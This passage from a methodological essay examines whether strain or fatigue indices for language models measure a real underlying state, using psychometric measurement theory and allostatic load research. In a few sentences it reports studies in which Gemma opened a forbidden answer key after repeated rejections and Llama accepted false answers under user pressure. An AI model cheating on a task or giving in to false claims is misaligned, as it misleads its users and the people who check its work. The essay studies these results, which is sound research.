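Published scores seem to describe different ones of these. Gupta and colleagues' load score concerns demand, since it depends only on the prompt. Abreu Filho's friction score concerns computation. Marwah and colleagues define fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence during generation, which is a temporary state.

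Computation is the easiest to measure. A standard model does nearly the same number of calculations for each token, except that attention has more tokens to cover as the text grows. The total depends mostly on how many tokens the model reads and writes, so a score that measured only computation would have no incremental validity over a token count.

### What persists in a transformer

During ordinary use, a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, so a copy that has handled a million conversations has the same weights as one that has handled none. The context, meaning all the text so far, changes during a conversation, as does a store of intermediate results called the cache. At each layer, every token produces a key, which determines how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they draw from it. The program keeps these keys and values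 in the cache to avoid computing them again. It adds new entries for each token without changing the old ones.

The weights and the text determine the cache, so running the same transcript through the model again would reproduce it, apart from small rounding differences. Some newer models replace part of the cache with a running summary of fixed size, but they compute that from the text too.

Even so, the cache may contain information that is not visible in the transcript. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to pick a topic, such as a food, write about it, and then judge whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. After the model had answered, they replaced the cached keys and values of the request with those of a request for a specific topic, such as haggis. In all eight subject areas they tried, a suitably timed replacement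 made the model wrongly attribute the start of its answer to somebody else. They conclude that the cache stores the topic the model intended to write about. However, the substituted request names its topic, so the model may have just compared its answer with what the user now seemed to have asked for.

Within one conversation, strain can mean demand, computation or a temporary state, but not lasting wear, because a new conversation starts without the old text or cache.

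The model itself carries nothing over between conversations. A program can save notes and paste them into the next conversation, as the engineer would when restarting the migration with a summary. A mistaken note could harm the new run, but it would do the same harm to a copy of the model that had done none of the earlier work, so the problem is in the notes.

A lasting change in the model requires more training. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 27B further on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. They then had the original and retrained models continue the same conversations, in which a user had rejected seven answers in a row. In one version of the experiment, the retrained model broke rules 16.3 percentage points less often. Training can therefore change how a model responds to a difficult history,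 although most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations. Training on failed runs might instead do damage that could reasonably count as wear, but this would depend on what developers trained the model to do, not on how long it had been working.

### What models represent about their own processing

A temporary state of strain would be more plausible if models kept track of how their own processing was going. G. and Lindsey found that models do this to some extent. They measured next-token entropy while five models read answers to the same 20 questions, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect grew with model size, but it was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, and a base model did not show it.

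This complicates any index that includes entropy. An agent reads a lot of text it did not write, such as files and error messages, so its entropy may change with the mix of text even when the work is going equally well. G. and Lindsey did not test such mixtures.

They also looked for information about entropy in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They grouped the activations by the entropy of the model's prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the activations contain information about entropy. But the curves for the model's own text and for another model's text lay in almost unrelated directions, even though the same model read both in the same chat format. A probe trained to read entropy on one kind of text might therefore fail on the other.

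Steering showed that the model hardly uses this information to set its entropy. G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards 20 entropy levels between 0 and 0.93. If the representation controlled entropy, the model's actual entropy should have changed by about 0.93 across these levels, but it changed by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 in web text. The representation is like the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond, which carry information about the word that the pond doesn't use.

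A representation of surprise had a much larger effect. Surprise is high when the model had given the latest token a low probability, and steering towards higher surprise raised entropy by roughly the intended amount. Entropy therefore depends partly on earlier tokens, and a series of unsurprising ones lowers the entropy of what follows. When G. and Lindsey generated text at low temperatures, entropy fell as the text went on, even in a base model, but it stayed about level at a temperature of 1. Such a fall would count as a symptom under the Fatigue Index, although it can result from how the program picks tokens.

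The activations also contained a running average of recent entropy, the closest thing in the study to a quantity that builds up. But the steering results concern only the next prediction and surprise, so they do not show whether the model uses the average.

### Demand and decline, measured directly

An experimenter can set the demand of a task in advance and count the errors, without looking inside the model. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to copy a meaningless text made of common nouns while applying a list of rules such as "replace every *lake* with *stone*". The number of rules is a good measure of demand because the rules are equally simple and do not interfere with one another, and a program can check each replacement. The experiment covered 1 to 256 rules, with 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements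 to check.

Kutomanov fitted a statistical model to separate the causes of error. Accuracy fell with the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words to replace, and how far the language model had got through its answer. In a request of typical difficulty where a replacement has a 95 per cent chance of being right, doubling the number of rules lowers that chance to about 92.5 per cent, according to the fitted curves. Moving the word twice as far into a long answer lowers it to about 57 per cent.

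The instruction capacity is the number of rules at which accuracy drops to 95 per cent. It was about 37 or 38 when replacements were rare and the text was short, and 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The higher figure is idealised, because the text would need at least 592 words for 37 rules to affect no more than one word in 16, and Kutomanov estimates that accuracy starts to fall with length at around 274 words.

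In about a third of the requests, the model skipped lines, merged them, or stopped early, so the rest of the answer no longer matched the text. Longer texts and denser replacements made this more likely, but extra rules did not for a given length and density. The model therefore seems to have at least two separate limits. A single strain score that rose near both would not show which one the model was approaching.

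Kutomanov points out that the laws may differ in other models. The method still provides an independent scale for testing strain indices. An index of demand should rise with the number of rules, preferably before accuracy starts to fall.

### Telling a carried state from the text

Because the cache is computed from the text, every effect of the past within a conversation is in some sense an effect of reading that text. We can still distinguish effects of the earlier text's content from effects of how hard the earlier work was. A model that repeats a false statement because it appears in the transcript is using the content. Strain is a more plausible explanation if the model does worse on an unrelated task after hard work than after easy work.

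One way to test this is to give the model the same request after different histories. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had answered a factual question correctly and then accepted a false answer under pressure from the user. When they asked again with the full conversation in view, the model was right in 16 cases. It was right in 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, and in 41 with no history. The difference was not significant in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested. Llama could still produce the right answer, so the pressure had done no lasting damage. But the full history contained the false answer and was longer, so the result is not evidence of strain.

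The histories should be equally long, so the choice of filler matters. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment in which two models could attend only to the evidence and the question, not to the filler. Performance still fell by at least 7.9 per cent with 30,000 tokens of filler, which suggested that length alone does harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this. At 32,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when neutral filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was hidden. Hiding the filler leaves long gaps between positions, which the model never encounters in training. Blank space cut one small model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, so it is not a safe substitute either. A fairer comparison would use hard and easy work of the same length, both fully visible to the model.

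Jhaveri and colleagues came closer to this. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. The model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time after rejections and 49 per cent after neutral replies. The number of turns was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. But a rejection is also evidence that the current approach is not working, and the model may try the answer key for that reason. A general state of strain might also have made the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, but the rejections did not. Steering towards desperation did not reproduce the misbehaviour either, though the researchers steered only weakly.

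The effect may also be specific to a few models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that only the Gemma and Gemini families showed strong negative emotions in its main tests.

A general state should also carry over between unrelated topics. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how often a behaviour such as refusal or hallucination was followed by more of the same. They added the probability that the behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31 across their datasets. However, they had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model is likely to refuse two similar questions even if it has no memory of the first. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the questions. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes a design that could separate these explanations,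 in which the model answers the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or in a new conversation for each question. Any pattern that remains in the separate conversations must come from the questions.

Recovery is another test, because a temporary state should fade after the demand ends. Jhaveri and colleagues found that the frustration expressed in Gemma's replies fell to almost nothing after one neutral turn, but its answers to a mood questionnaire remained more negative. Dutta and colleagues examined 47 conversations in which Llama had given in to ordinary disagreement. Llama was right in 24 cases when they asked again immediately, in 33 after five neutral exchanges, and in 39 without any conversation history. This is a partial recovery, although the disagreement was still in the context, only further back.

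*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured the gap between a model's answers after pressure and its answers in a clean conversation, and tested how the gap changed as the pressure was removed step by step. An instruction to start afresh left a gap of 0.462. Removing the strongest turn reduced it to 0.408, and removing the medium one as well reduced it to 0.278. The gap fell close to zero only when all the pressure was removed. This is consistent with an effect that lasts only while the pressuring text remains in the conversation.

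Restarting a conversation should therefore clear any strain that built up in it, but can also remove useful information. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy that used fresh conversations to check changed answers. It eliminated the two persistent false answers in one set of 200 cases. In another set, where the user's corrections were genuine, right answers fell from 163 out of 200 to none.

Researchers can also raise the load in steps and then lower it again. If only the current load matters, the model should do equally well at a given load in both directions. A difference between the two directions is called hysteresis. *When Regulation Has Memory* (Ziegler, 2026) demonstrates it in a simulation, not of a language model but of a small mathematical system with a controller that steers its entropy toward a target. Ziegler raised the target from 0.15 to 0.45 and brought it back without resetting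 anything. At the same target, the controller generally applied weaker corrections on the way back. This is expected, because the controller's formula has a built-in memory: it sets the strength of each correction by adjusting the previous one. A standard transformer has no such running variable apart from the text and its cache.

A researcher could apply the test to a language model by raising the number of Kutomanov's rules from 5 to 40 and lowering it back to 5 in one conversation, then comparing accuracy at 20 rules on the way up and on the way down. The measurement on the way down always comes later, when the context is longer. A second conversation of the same length, with 20 rules throughout, would show how much of any difference is due to length.

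The cache allows a more direct test. A researcher gives a model a hard stretch of work and then an easy one, and deletes the hard stretch. The researcher can then either recompute the cache for the remaining text or keep the entries computed while the hard stretch was in view. The text is the same in both cases, so a difference in later behaviour would suggest that the hard work had left a trace. Keeping the old entries also leaves a gap in the positions, which could itself affect behaviour, so the researcher would have to repeat the procedure with an easy stretch in place of the hard one. None of the strain indices described so far has passed such a test.

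### What a loaded name adds

In 1948, the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished between two kinds of theoretical term. An intervening variable has no meaning beyond the observed relationships it summarizes. A hypothetical construct is a supposed entity or process that nobody has observed directly, and claims about it go beyond the data that suggested it. Giving an intervening variable a name like "fatigue" can make it look like a hypothetical construct.

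Kutomanov's "fatigue capacity" is an example. It is the length, estimated from a fitted curve, at which an answer's accuracy would fall to 95 per cent because of length alone. For GPT-4o mini, this is about 3,300 words. Kutomanov proposes that accuracy falls because the rules get further away as the answer grows, whereas the name suggests that the model tires as it writes and that a rest would help. If repeating the rules halfway through restored accuracy, that would support Kutomanov's explanation, and "fatigue" would be a misleading name.

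Jhaveri and colleagues use the term "functional welfare" for behaviour and dispositions that resemble signs of welfare and vary with how well the model represents itself as doing. They hold that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps explain the model's behaviour, which sounds like an intervening variable. But their definition also assumes an internal representation of success and failure, which is a hypothetical construct. In their experiments, different indicators peaked in different situations, and they concluded that there was probably a family of related states. They reported the indicators separately instead of combining them, which seems wise when it is unclear whether one term applies to them all.

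The name matters especially when people ask whether a model is suffering. A high strain score is not by itself evidence of suffering. Its signals can change with text length, sampling method or who wrote the text, and nobody has shown that any of them accompanies an experience in a model. Expressions of distress are also weak evidence, because models learn from human writing how people react to failure. Researchers have found that emotion vectors (directions in the activations linked to emotions) track local content, not a persistent state. Jhaveri and colleagues leave the question of moral status open, because they argue that functional welfare affects a model's behaviour whether or not the model has moral status.

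A low score is not evidence that a model is free of suffering either. Jhaveri and colleagues discuss an objection from Xiao and colleagues, who point out that development shapes both a model and the indicators of its welfare, so ordinary development decisions can produce or suppress the evidence. For example, a small amount of extra training removed Gemma's expressions of frustration when its answers were rejected. We cannot tell from calmer replies alone whether the training removed an internal state or only its expression.

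## Do the signals share one underlying cause?

The designers of a strain index combine its signals, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues kept their indicators separate. Combining signals makes sense only if they belong together. They may do so because one condition of the language model causes them all, or because the designer defines strain as consisting of them. Each case has its own measurement model, and evidence for one measurement model may be irrelevant to the other.

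### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, the construct causes the signals, as an infection causes both a fever and a cough. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the standard equation for signal $i$:

$$y_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the construct, $\lambda_i$ is the loading (how strongly the construct affects the signal), and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. If the errors are unrelated and every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two signals is the product of their loadings. Entropy with a loading of 0.9 and drift with a loading of 0.6 would correlate at 0.54. Strain would fully explain this correlation, so the two signals would be uncorrelated among runs with the same strain. Psychometricians call this requirement local independence.

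In a formative model, the signals make up the construct:

$$\eta = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

*Studying Socioeconomic Status* (2022) uses the example of socioeconomic status, which consists of income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. Someone who earns a degree gains status even if their income stays the same, so the parts don't have to correlate. Some models of this kind, called formative models, also include an error term for parts the researcher left out.

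| | Reflective model | Formative model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a signal | The index becomes less precise but measures the same thing | The index measures something else |
| Changing one signal directly | Strain stays the same | Strain changes |
| Finding no correlation among the signals | Counts against the model | Is compatible with the model |
| Disproving the model | The signals stay correlated when strain is fixed, or fail to move together when it changes | The signals affect outcomes in ways that a single sum cannot describe |

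Suppose high entropy raises the dashboard's strain score, and the engineer lowers the sampling temperature so that entropy falls. In the reflective model, the language model is as strained as before, and the dashboard now understates its strain. In the formative model, strain has fallen, because entropy is part of strain by definition.

It is unclear whether the Fatigue Index is a reflective measure. Its formula is a weighted sum, but Marwah and colleagues write as if fatigue made a model attend less to its instructions, which is a reflective claim. The formula is compatible with either reading, since researchers also use weighted sums to estimate reflective constructs. A diagram with arrows from fatigue to the signals would not show which reading is correct either. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (2026) warns that such arrows are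 hypotheses and do not prove the direction of causation. The choice matters for validity because Borsboom's causal account requires the reflective reading.

### Where a formative construct gets its meaning

The designer of a formative index can set the weights directly, as Marwah and colleagues did. Estimating them from data is harder, because the signals alone don't show how much each should count. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* explains that the researcher also needs at least two variables that the construct affects.

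*Studying Socioeconomic Status* gives an example in which researchers take what two outcomes, prosociality and depression, have in common, then find out how income, education, prestige and wealth relate to it. "Status" then means whatever the outcomes share, which may not be what the researchers intended. Methodologists call this interpretational confounding. An index of strain would have the same problem. If one team estimated the weights from repetition and failed software tests, and another from refusals and deception, they could get two different indices, both called strain.

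According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018), most authors now reject formative measurement because they think a formative construct has no real empirical meaning. Bollen and Diamantopoulos, whom it names as exceptions, reply that constructs exist independently of their measures, that theory determines whether a signal causes a construct or results from it, and that reflective models can suffer from interpretational confounding too. For example, a factor based on four versions of entropy and one measure of attention would mostly measure entropy, whatever its name.

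This reply works for socioeconomic status because sociologists had a good idea of what status was before anyone estimated any weights. It works less well for strain because designers have not yet agreed on a theory of what strain consists of.

A formative index is still testable, because if the signals affect outcomes only through their weighted sum, their relative importance must be the same for every outcome. For example, if entropy counts twice as much as drift in predicting failed software tests, it should also count twice as much in predicting ignored instructions. If drift matters more for ignored instructions, no single weighted sum can represent both effects, and the designer should report the signals separately.

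### Factor studies of allostatic load

Allostatic load is a useful precedent because researchers have tested whether reflective models fit it. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the loadings for a structure chosen in advance and measures how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI), a common measure of fit, compares the model with one in which the variables are uncorrelated. A value of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

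Early results favoured a single factor. Seeman, Gruenewald and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling multisystem biological risk in young adults*, found a "metafactor" above six biological systems that captured 84 per cent of the variance in the associations between them. McCaffery, Marsland and colleagues (2012), in *Factor Structure Underlying Components of Allostatic Load*, studied 645 adults aged 30 to 54 who took no drugs that might distort the measurements. Their model had one general factor above six narrower ones, which were blood pressure, blood fats, insulin resistance, body fat, inflammation and the vagus nerve's control of the heart. It fitted the data well, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.97.

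But a model with two general factors fitted significantly better. One covered all six systems, and the other covered only the four that belong to the metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risks for diabetes and heart disease. McCaffery and colleagues took this as evidence that allostatic load is more than the metabolic syndrome. They also acknowledged that their measurements might be "an extended cardiometabolic risk profile" rather than a distinct construct. They had no data on the stress hormones cortisol, epinephrine and norepinephrine, so they could not test whether the general factor was related to them.

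*Modeling Multisystem Physiological Dysregulation* (Wiley, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2016) included those hormones among 23 biomarkers from seven systems, measured in 1,255 Americans aged 34 to 84. It compared two models. In the second-order model, allostatic load affects the systems, which in turn affect the biomarkers. In the bifactor model, allostatic load affects every biomarker directly, and each system has a separate effect on its own biomarkers. The bifactor model fit the data better on the comparative fit index (0.967, compared with 0.928).

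Wiley and colleagues concluded that a common factor underlies the biomarkers, which fits the theory. But the general factor was most closely related to insulin resistance (0.65) and two markers of inflammation (0.55 and 0.53), while systolic blood pressure loaded at only 0.12. People who scored high on the factor tended to have less cortisol (−0.31) and less epinephrine (−0.27), although in the theory these stress hormones start the damage. Wiley and colleagues suggest that an overnight stay at a research centre may have affected the cortisol readings, and they note that researchers disagree about whether high or low resting cortisol is healthier. Even so, a factor with these loadings looks more like metabolic and inflammatory risk than accumulated stress.

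Crook and Booth (2016), in *Considering the Appropriateness of the Factor Analytic Operationalization of Allostatic Load*, argue that a reflective model is wrong for allostatic load. Such a model requires a common cause, but a general factor calculated from correlations does not show what that cause could be. It also requires local independence, meaning that the biomarkers are correlated only through the common cause, but biomarkers affect one another. For example, genetic studies indicate that a higher body mass index raises blood pressure and inflammation.

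The model also requires the signals to be interchangeable, so that the factor keeps its meaning when researchers use a different set. Wiley and colleagues tested this by removing one system at a time, and the remaining loadings hardly changed. Crook and Booth call this a weak test because most of the biomarkers stay the same each time. They would prefer to calculate two scores from non-overlapping sets of biomarkers and check whether they agree.

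They also point out that the general factor explained only about 11 per cent of the variance in the biomarkers. This is compatible with a CFI of 0.967, because fit depends on how well a model reproduces the correlations, whether they are strong or weak. The bifactor model's better fit may also be weak evidence for it, because fit measures can favour bifactor models when the true structure contains small links that neither model includes. Crook and Booth suggest treating allostatic load as formative, or modelling the biomarkers as a network.

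In a published reply, the bifactor team defended the 11 per cent. They pointed out that the biomarkers have different biological roles and cover different periods, from about three months for glycated haemoglobin to a single moment for blood pressure. The 11 per cent also came on top of what age and sex explained. They thought most studies had too few biomarkers to split into two sets. They agreed that one latent factor is unlikely to cause all 23 biomarkers, but argued that the factor still describes something that emerges across several systems, whether from one cause or from many links.

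That defence is reasonable for a summary score, but it means giving up the claim that the general factor causes the biomarker levels. Without that claim, a reflective model isn't evidence of a construct. The team also tried a network analysis, which placed cortisol, epinephrine, norepinephrine and DHEA-S upstream of the other biomarkers. This result fits the theory of allostatic load better than the general factor does, although the team acknowledged that the method assumes no unmeasured variable affects several biomarkers at once.

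More recent studies have not settled the question. In *Genomic structural equation modeling elucidates the genetic mechanisms underlying allostatic load*, Chai, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted one factor to the genetic correlations among five traits. The loadings ranged from 0.839 for C-reactive protein to 0.246 for systolic blood pressure. The model fit well (CFI = 0.964), but Chai and colleagues write that their approach does not imply that the factor is specific to allostatic load.

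*Assessing Measurement Invariance in Allostatic Load between Black and White Adolescents* (Collins, Holochwost and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-factor model of eight biomarkers from 1,181 Americans aged 8 to 19. The full model did not fit, with a CFI of 0.86. C-reactive protein, albumin, total cholesterol and pulse had no significant relation to the factor, so Collins and colleagues dropped them. The CFI rose to 0.99 with the remaining four biomarkers: systolic blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure, waist circumference and creatinine, a waste product measured in urine.

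The improvement is weak support for a common factor, because the same data were used to choose which biomarkers to keep. The shorter model is also much harder to refute, because it has only one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way the data could contradict it, while the full model had 19. Among white adolescents, the factor accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in waist circumference, so it was nearly equivalent to waist size. Waist size and blood pressure both tend to rise as children grow, and the model as described does not adjust for age. The factor may therefore reflect growing up more than wear from stress.

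### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Text length could do to a strain index what growth may have done to these biomarkers. Suppose three signals each correlate 0.8 with the number of tokens so far, and nothing else connects them. Any two of them then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.8 for each signal, and a designer could easily call the factor strain. To see what remains when length is held fixed, we can use the formula for a partial correlation:

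$$r_{12\cdot L} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1L}\,r_{2L}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1L}^2)(1-r_{2L}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.36} = 0$$

Among texts of the same length, the signals have nothing to do with one another.

The usual checks would not reveal that the three signals all track length. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the parts of a score agree, would be 0.84, which most researchers would consider good. Averaging the signals would make the problem worse. Their errors partly cancel, so the average correlates 0.92 with length, more than any signal does alone. The composite would measure length well, but the engineer can already measure length directly by counting tokens.

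With only three signals, as in the Fatigue Index, a good fit is almost no evidence of a shared cause. The model has three adjustable loadings and only three correlations to match, so it can nearly always fit the data exactly. For example, loadings of about 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 reproduce correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Three positive correlations will usually pass the test, whatever process produced them. A fourth signal makes it much easier for the model to fail, and adding more makes the test stricter.

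The signals can also correlate because they affect one another. Crook and Booth cite work on intelligence showing that mutual influences can produce positive correlations without a common cause. In a language model, the signals would influence one another through the text it generates. Low entropy and repetition reinforce each other, and the repetition may also draw attention away from the prompt and move the activations away from their starting point. The signals would then rise and fall together without a separate state of strain causing them.

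An experimenter could test for this by having the model read text it did not write. The model's entropy then has no effect on the next token, so this feedback cannot occur. If the signals correlate much less on this text than on the model's own, mutual influence probably explains part of the original correlation. The comparison needs care because G. and Lindsey found that models have lower entropy on their own text.

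### Three signals from one forward pass

Another problem is that a model computes entropy, drift and attention in the same forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token. In the Fatigue Index, drift and entropy both come from the last layer's activations at the current token, and attention in that layer helps produce those activations. Any disturbance in them, whatever its cause, can therefore affect several signals at once.

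This makes local independence implausible. In the original allostatic load index, the measurements came from urine, blood, a blood pressure cuff and a tape measure, so a faulty cuff would not affect the cortisol reading. The three signals of the Fatigue Index are more like Campbell and Fiske's example of hunger and thirst scores taken from a single activity wheel, where a fault in the wheel would affect both scores.

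For a given language model, all three signals depend only on the text so far, so they trivially share a cause. But properties of the text such as its length, language, difficulty and amount of repetition could each affect the signals by a different route. Under the reflective model, the correlations must all come from one condition of the language model, which is a much stronger claim.

If strain is the one underlying cause of the signals, changes that raise strain should move the signals in the same proportions, because such changes affect them only through strain. Extra instructions, shuffled statements and repeated rejections should all produce the same pattern, perhaps at different strengths. If extra instructions mainly raise entropy and rejections mainly raise drift, the signals are responding to different things.

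Existing results give some reason to doubt a single cause. Gupta and colleagues found that a probe could detect shuffled statements almost perfectly from the activations, while entropy detected them little better than chance. In Marwah and colleagues' data, the most repetitive texts tended to have higher penalties for entropy and drift but a lower penalty for attention. This pattern is hard to reconcile with one state of fatigue that raises all three. It doesn't refute a formative index, whose parts may move in different directions, but there must still be a reason to combine those parts.

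### Separating a construct from size

Model size causes a problem in benchmark comparisons very similar to the one with text length. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on unrelated tasks correlate, and model size may appear in a factor analysis as a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) presents a method that includes size explicitly.

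The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, such as following a logical argument, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters. Subtracting these predictions lowered the average correlation to 0.48. Model size therefore explained part of the agreement between tasks, but far from all of it, unlike length in the invented example.

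Kearns calls the method the structured capabilities model. In simplified notation, it has two steps:

$$c_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + u_{kj} \qquad\qquad b_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,c_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is capability $k$ of model $j$, $n_j$ is its number of parameters, and $u_{kj}$ is the part of the capability that size does not explain. The score $b_{ij}$ on task $i$ depends on the capabilities and an error term $e_{ij}$. Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship. The method thus treats size as an influence on capabilities, and capabilities as an influence on scores.

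An ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the explained variance and was clearly related to size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size. But a version with the transformed scores and no size term gave almost the same result, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the transformation, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

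The size term did improve two measures that weigh statistical fit against complexity, although the CFI fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.978. Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, using the weaker models' scores to predict the stronger models' scores. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that does not separate out measurement error. Kearns's method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

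The sample is also less informative than it looks, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. In an earlier study of the leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns makes no causal claims for the method and notes that the tasks do not cover safety or alignment.

Each row in Kearns's data is a model, but a strain index is supposed to follow one model from hour to hour. Factors that distinguish models from one another may not describe how any of them changes during a task. To use this approach on internal signals, researchers would therefore have to compare separate runs of the same model, measuring each run several times. They would also have to account for the similarity of measurements from the same run, as Wiley and colleagues did for participants from the same family.

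Text length would replace model size, probably along with prompt length, temperature and task difficulty. Each signal would also need its own curve. An S-shaped curve suits accuracy, which ranges from chance to perfect, but attention to the first 64 tokens falls roughly in inverse proportion to text length if the model spreads its attention evenly. Three signals would be too few, and having several of each kind would help show which correlations come from how the signals are computed.

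The direction of the effects is a harder problem. Kearns plausibly assumes that size improves scores through capabilities, but length may act in two ways. It may cause real strain, and it may also lower attention to the prompt by dilution, whether or not the model is strained. Researchers who let length act only through strain will count dilution as strain, while removing everything related to length may remove real strain too. Correlations alone cannot separate these effects when length may affect every signal in both ways.

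Researchers could partly separate the effects of length and demand by keeping the prompt the same length while raising the demand, for example by replacing neutral text with more of Kutomanov's rules. If the signals still rise together, length cannot be the reason. If they no longer correlate, the index was probably measuring length.

### What it takes to compare scores

Suppose that strain does cause the signals in two language models. A score of 0.8 may still mean different things in each. To see why, we can add an intercept $\tau_i$ to the reflective equation, which is the value of the signal when strain is zero:

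$$y_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Suppose strain runs from 0 to 1 and adds up to 0.5 to entropy in both of two models. Without strain, one model has an entropy of 0.3 and the other 3.2. The first model reaches only 0.8 under maximum strain, so comparing their entropy would wrongly rank the second as more strained even when it is under no strain. Marwah and colleagues' comparison of nine models shows that entropy differences of this size are realistic.

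Measurement invariance holds when a score means the same thing in different groups, which here are different models or settings. Researchers usually test it in steps, adding a requirement each time.

| Step | What must be the same in both models | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which signals belong to which construct | Using the same structure for both |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing changes in strain |
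| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing levels of strain |

In the example above, the loadings are equal but the intercepts are not. A rise of 0.25 in entropy means the same increase in strain in both models, but an entropy of 0.8 means different levels of strain. Using one alarm threshold for all models therefore requires scalar invariance.

Collins and colleagues found this pattern in their four biomarkers. Requiring equal loadings for Black and white adolescents did not make the fit significantly worse (p = 0.071), but requiring equal intercepts did. Average waist circumference, which dominated the factor, differed by only 1.4 centimetres, while average creatinine was about 30 per cent higher in the Black group. A difference in the common factor cannot easily explain both figures. They therefore warn against comparing average allostatic load between the two groups. Scalar invariance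 requires that people with the same load have the same expected level of each biomarker in both groups. Collins and colleagues sometimes describe it as equal average levels of the biomarkers, which is too strict, because the averages may differ if the groups really differ in allostatic load.

Wiley and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for age and sex, partly because they used a different standard. Their model also fit significantly worse when loadings and intercepts were held equal across groups, so it would have failed the test that Collins and colleagues used. They accepted invariance because the CFI fell by less than 0.01. With a large sample, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so it makes sense to consider the size of the change. A designer who can run a language model thousands of times should decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

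The engineer's dashboard follows only one model, but it still needs invariance across activities. It may show 0.3 after the model spends an hour reading documentation and 0.8 after an hour writing code, and code tends to have low entropy for reasons unrelated to strain. Unless the intercepts are the same for both activities, the rise does not show that strain has increased. A probe can fail even before intercepts are compared if the direction it reads changes with the kind of text, as G. and Lindsey found for entropy.

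Passing these tests would not be quite enough for a published index, because the tests apply to the latent factor, not the weighted sum that people use. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) makes this distinction for an index that counts words in company documents. The paper fits reflective models without claiming that the index is reflective, because people who compare companies, sectors and years already assume a common measurement model. Researchers could examine a strain index in the same way. Even if its designers call it formative, anyone who applies one threshold to several language models assumes that the same score means the same thing in each.

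## How should the signals be weighted and combined?

A designer who has good reasons to combine several signals must still choose a rule for combining them. Two rules applied to the same measurements can give the highest strain score to different runs of a model. The choice of rule always affects what the score means. Under certain conditions it hardly affects how well the score predicts an outcome, but a strain index may not meet those conditions.

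### Five rules applied to the same runs

Suppose the engineer has records of six database migrations. The table gives invented penalties for each migration, where 1 is worst, as in the Fatigue Index. The last column shows how many software tests failed afterwards.

| Run | Attention | Drift | Entropy | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 8 |
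| C | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 7 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 9 |
| E | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 7 |
| F | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1 |

The next table shows the scores for these runs under five rules, one per column. The highest score in each column marks the most strained run under that rule.

| Run | Count | Average z-score | First principal component | Fitted weights | Theory weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
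| A | 1 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 4.2 | 0.68 |
| B | 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 7.6 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 6.7 | 0.82 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 9.1 | 0.68 |
| E | 1 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 7.5 | 0.76 |
| F | 0 | −1.47 | −2.65 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
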